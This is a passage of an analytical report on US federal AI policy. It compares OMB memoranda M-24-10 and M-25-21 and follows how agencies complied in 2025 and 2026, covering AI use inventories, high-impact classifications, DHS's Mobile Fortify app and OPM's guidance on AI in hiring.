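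M-24-10 would have required VA to test whether the CAN score worked equally well for different racial groups. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* describes a project with two VA offices to make the score fairer. It notes evidence of unintended bias in similar algorithms, though nobody had shown such bias at VA. VA can continue such work under M-25-21, but the memorandum does not plainly require it.

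Vought also removed several entries from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, including election and voting infrastructure, emotion detection, and nearly all uses in education, such as detecting cheating and monitoring students online. Decisions on federal student aid probably still fall under the entry for federal benefits and loans. The removed uses can still be high-impact if they meet the definition, but an agency that decides they do not meet it does not have to write or publish a determination.

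Another removed entry covered copying a person's likeness or voice without consent. Manoj Saxena of the Responsible AI Institute called this omission "a missed opportunity" in Washington Technology, because such fakes were already causing harm. He otherwise welcomed the formal management of high-impact AI.

### Tidier drafting or weaker protection?

Friedler and Selbst see two main changes within a structure that OMB largely kept: a shift toward risk regulation, in which the agency manages hazards and individuals have fewer rights to invoke, and weaker protection against discrimination. As evidence of the shift, they cite the removal of the notice and opt-out requirements and the use of a single category, which resembles the "high risk" category in the European Union's AI Act.

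Friedler and Selbst also consider whether OMB cut text for brevity rather than to weaken the rules. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words, compared with about 14,700 in M-24-10, and some of the cut text was repetitive. M-24-10 had one instruction to monitor all consequential AI and another to monitor rights-impacting AI for discrimination. Once the categories merged, an editor could have dropped the second instruction as redundant. M-24-10 also had to explain to agencies how to assess AI, which was perhaps no longer necessary in M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst find this explanation plausible for the shorter rules on impact assessments, but they think OMB probably weakened the text on discrimination on purpose. The complete absence of the two words is good evidence for their view. Repetition cannot explain the loss of notice and the opt-out either, since no equivalent remains.

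Friedler contributed to M-24-10 and helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. That personal stake could encourage the article's emphasis on M-24-10's lasting influence, although anyone can check the textual comparisons.

Other critics differed on how much of the previous administration's approach survived. Goodman (2025) wrote in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the administration had all but erased that approach and that testing requirements were gone. Goodman was mainly discussing the procurement memorandum, M-25-22, and M-25-21 still requires testing. Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State University, found "more overlap than I expected" despite important omissions, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Washington Technology that agencies must make sure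 AI is fair and safe before it helps decide who gets a job or a benefit, and must stop using it when it is not.

The administration defended the cuts in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Friedler and Selbst quote, by crediting the memorandum with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". In the memorandum, Vought told agencies to write understandable policies with the fewest requirements necessary for trustworthy use.

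The single category is defensible. Many systems affect both rights and safety, and Young had put the same long entry on medical AI in the lists of uses presumed to affect each. Merging the categories saves agencies a classification step and extends appeals and feedback to safety uses that previously lacked them. But OMB could have merged them and kept the requirements for notice and disparity testing for the uses where they make sense.

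Friedler and Selbst argue that the effect of either text depends on whether the administration in office enforces it, and the 2024 inventories support their argument. VA reported 145 rights- or safety-impacting uses and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but it wrote thorough evaluations for the deployed systems without extensions. The Department of Justice reported 140 such uses and obtained no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every deployed use it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

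## From paper to practice, September 2025 to December 2026

The first public documents required by M-25-21 were due on September 30, 2025. Every agency that used AI had to publish a compliance plan, and each CFO Act agency had to publish a strategy. The trade publication FedScoop, in *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), found about 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen CFO Act agencies. The Department of Justice and NASA mentioned the government shutdown when reporters asked, and Justice and the Department of Defense said they were working to post their documents later. The shutdown began on October 1, so it could have prolonged a delay but could not have caused any agency to miss the deadline.

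### What the compliance plans contained

Agencies named nearly the same obstacles as in their 2024 plans, mainly poor access to good data, inadequate IT infrastructure, a shortage of people with AI skills, and tight resources. The Department of Transportation blamed "structural impediments to execution", including its security and compliance processes. The Department of Energy repeated its 2024 complaints almost word for word. One was that staff could not use the latest AI tools while the services were awaiting authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud products. Two small agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, named no specific barriers.

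These answers partly support the White House's argument that bureaucracy had slowed adoption, since the common barriers FedScoop listed included security approvals. But the list did not include the safeguards for consequential AI, and the barriers it did include apparently remained six months after M-25-21 replaced M-24-10.

Agencies differed more in how they identified high-impact uses. Energy set up a working group that wrote a checklist. Labor created an impact assessment form. Transportation has a committee that advises its chief AI officer on how AI affects rights and safety. It also has a mandatory database that tracks determinations, waivers and risk plans. Three small financial agencies reported no high-impact uses and briefly described how they would assess future ones.

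Seventeen of the 20 plans addressed waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote only that it planned to develop a process. No agency said it had granted a waiver.

### The 2025 inventories

The shutdown also delayed the yearly inventories, and the administration moved their publication deadline from December 2, 2025, to January 28, 2026. OMB allowed agencies to report collectively on twenty common uses of commercial AI, such as summarizing reports and generating code, unless a use was high-impact.

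Agencies had to fill in nine risk fields for each fully deployed high-impact use, including ones on testing, the impact assessment, independent review and appeals. Only one required an explanation in the agency's own words. The others were multiple choice or checkboxes, so an agency could report that it had tested a system without describing the test. Agencies did not have to fill in these fields for pilots or systems still in development.

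Federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 AI uses in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave a total of 3,611 but put the growth at 105 percent because it used a lower 2024 figure of 1,757. That figure is probably an early count, since FedScoop reported that the 2024 inventory ultimately had 2,133 uses.

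Even 70 percent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began reporting research and development projects that it had left out before. Without NASA, the increase is about 51 percent. Growth was also fast before M-25-21. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Agencies told GAO that they found it hard to comply with federal policies while keeping up with generative AI.

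Chatbots spread widely across federal agencies in 2025. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had given 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the risk labels in agencies' 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies listed 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, or 16.5 percent of the total, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3 percent. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses without a label in 2024 gained one. The new category therefore covered mostly the same systems, as Friedler and Selbst had expected from the memo's text.

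Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The memorandum's test is whether it is *a* principal basis, which is easier to meet. If agencies looked for a single main basis, they applied the wrong test. Across the government, agencies classified 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not". Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many systems that have little effect on the result.

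The share of high-impact uses varied widely among agencies. It was 59 percent at VA, 36 percent at Justice and 23 percent at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed two out of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

Some of HHS's decisions look reasonable and others do not. One system, built with Palantir, pulls facts from notices about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. HHS had called it safety-impacting in 2024, but now reasoned that it only extracts data and checks for missing items. That is a plausible reading of the definition, although a mistake could do serious harm. A planned tool for reviewing nursing scholarship essays would "do the first cut at scoring", which could easily determine who gets a scholarship, yet HHS did not even list it as presumed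 high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) questioned whether HHS had read the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and noted that its justifications were two sentences long. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB had also told them to update their inventories accordingly. Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results that month.

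| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in development; no completed independent review |
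| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | No information on appeals for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabeled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all requirements |
| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | No reply to FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory; said it had ended no use for non-compliance | No risk labels in the inventory |
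| Commerce, HHS, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No public update | No reply to FedScoop |

VA's result is the most substantial, because its 90 uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But Friedler was disappointed with VA's entries in the government-wide inventory, because VA had explained its safeguards in more detail in 2024. She said VA might be taking the same care and publishing less about it.

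NASA and EPA had a more basic problem, because M-25-21 has no grace period after the deadline for an agency still working on a required practice. Without a waiver, each agency should have stopped the AI use until it met the requirements. EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its uses and would take "any necessary corrective actions".

Relabeling can be legitimate. Copilot is a general office assistant, and most of what it drafts is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's benefits or safety. The Energy Department's earlier high-impact label may have been too cautious.

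The only waiver FedScoop described was for a tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. According to the tool's inventory entry, the CAIO waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB. But the entry also lists the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed neither a review nor a waiver. Anex-Ries thought waivers could become more common and would be a useful sign of how well agencies were carrying out the safeguards.

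An agency that published no update could still have completed the work and documented it internally, so a missing update does not prove that it kept using non-compliant AI. But outsiders cannot check that, and OMB had asked for the updates. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024 and found it "pretty concerning" that some still struggled to report progress. DHS had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse for missing a legal obligation, because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

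### Mobile Fortify and the rest of the Homeland Security inventory

Mobile Fortify was the most contentious of the DHS systems. Immigration officers use the phone app to photograph a person and compare their face or fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using it in May 2025, a month after OMB issued M-25-21.

DHS listed the app as high-impact in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects. It was still developing monitoring and had no fail-safe or appeals process. The impact assessment should come before deployment, but ICE could argue in January that it still had until April to document compliance. After that deadline, it had to finish the work, obtain a waiver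 or stop using the app.

DHS posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had generally filled in the risk fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. The article does not mention Mobile Fortify, so it does not show whether ICE completed the missing steps. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with the uses that previously had no information about safeguards. DHS did not respond before publication.

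Other entries changed in ways that reduced what the public could see:

- CBP relabeled an identity tool for travelers as "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason, and deleted the risk information it had already entered.
- ICE moved its license plate tracking tool back to pilot status and deleted its risk fields, all of which had read "in-progress". DHS had listed the tool as operational since September 2025.
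- ICE listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. In January it had listed the tool as still in pre-deployment.

ICE did not explain why it relabeled its license plate tool as a pilot. The tool could qualify for the pilot exemption if ICE had cut back use of the tool and its CAIO had certified the pilot, but not if officers kept using it as before.

DHS also gave better accounts of some systems. It explained why it had downgraded a visa database search, and it reclassified a Transportation Security Administration tool as high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, which rated on a scale of one to five how likely a person was to evade immigration authorities. It also retired a tool, in use only since January, that scored job applicants' résumés with OpenAI's GPT-4.

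A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but it lets the department's CAIO waive any requirement, including the bans, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of CDT objected to this new power because "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Also that month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would enable the monitoring of a million people. It said it would assess whether any AI the contractor used was consistent with the directive.

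The waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the CAIO cannot use it to avoid M-25-21's minimum practices more easily than the memorandum allows. The ban on surveillance is DHS's own rule and has no equivalent in M-25-21, so the memorandum would not stop the CAIO from waiving it, though other laws might.

### Hiring: when is a résumé screener high-impact?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, wanted agencies to use more AI in hiring. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* complained that hiring took 87 days on average and that agencies were reading the high-impact standard too cautiously.

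OPM's director responded with guidance on August 27, 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants (including résumé screening), checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring.

M-25-21 presumes that AI used for "pre-employment screening" is high-impact. Kupor accepts this but argues that an agency can rebut the presumption if an official independently reviews the application, judges it against the requirements and justifies the decision from the record. The decision is then based on the official's review rather than the AI's summary. The AI must also point to the documents it relied on. If officials merely approve its output, the use is high-impact. The agency must also document its finding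 to the CAIO, so the presumption still has some effect under Kupor's reading.

That argument fits the memorandum's text, but it is harder to apply in practice. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the AI marks 400 as unqualified. If the official reads only the other 100 applications, the AI's output is a principal basis for rejecting the 400. To stay outside the high-impact category, the official has to read all 500, and then the AI saves much less time.

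Kupor makes this point less clear by also telling agencies to establish accuracy through sampling and quality checks "sufficient to support the official's reliance". Sampling is a sensible way to test a tool, but an official who relies on the tool for applications outside the sample has not independently reviewed those applications.

The guidance goes furthest on AI that rates and ranks candidates, which Kupor considers typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies the result. But an official can check that a score follows from the plan without judging the candidate, and the score still determines who ranks first. It therefore seems better to treat such a tool as high-impact, as ICE had done with its own résumé scorer.

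In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (FedScoop, 2026), Anex-Ries said the clear instructions were generally a positive step. He was most worried about the treatment of applicant evaluation, because a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly influence a hiring decision while the tool is not subject to the minimum practices. Kupor and Anex-Ries agree that the high-impact label does not forbid a use. An agency can screen résumés with AI if it tests the tool, assesses its effects and monitors it. OPM developed its views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB determinations, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

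Independent review also takes staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he meant cuts to the department's resources and contract support. Rojas would let AI agents run without a person in the loop only if they had minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong risk management framework.

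His remark was about AI agents and IT security, not hiring or the department's policy under M-25-21. The memorandum does not require a person to approve every output. But if other offices are as short of staff, they will struggle to do the reading that Kupor's exemption depends on, and their screening tools should then count as high-impact.

### Is M-25-21 still in force?

M-25-21 appears to remain in force in December 2026, with no sign that OMB has amended or replaced it. In late August, Kupor told agencies that M-25-21 takes precedence over his guidance where the two conflict. The DHS directive that took effect in September follows the memorandum in its provisions on sharing AI code and models.

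In December 2025, OMB issued another AI memorandum, which adds rules for contracts and leaves M-25-21 in place. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies for AI contracts, and it expires after two years unless the OMB director extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" did not change existing legal definitions, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, so M-25-21 covers the same systems as before.

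Agencies' next compliance plans are due by September 30, 2027, or within 180 days of any update to the memorandum.
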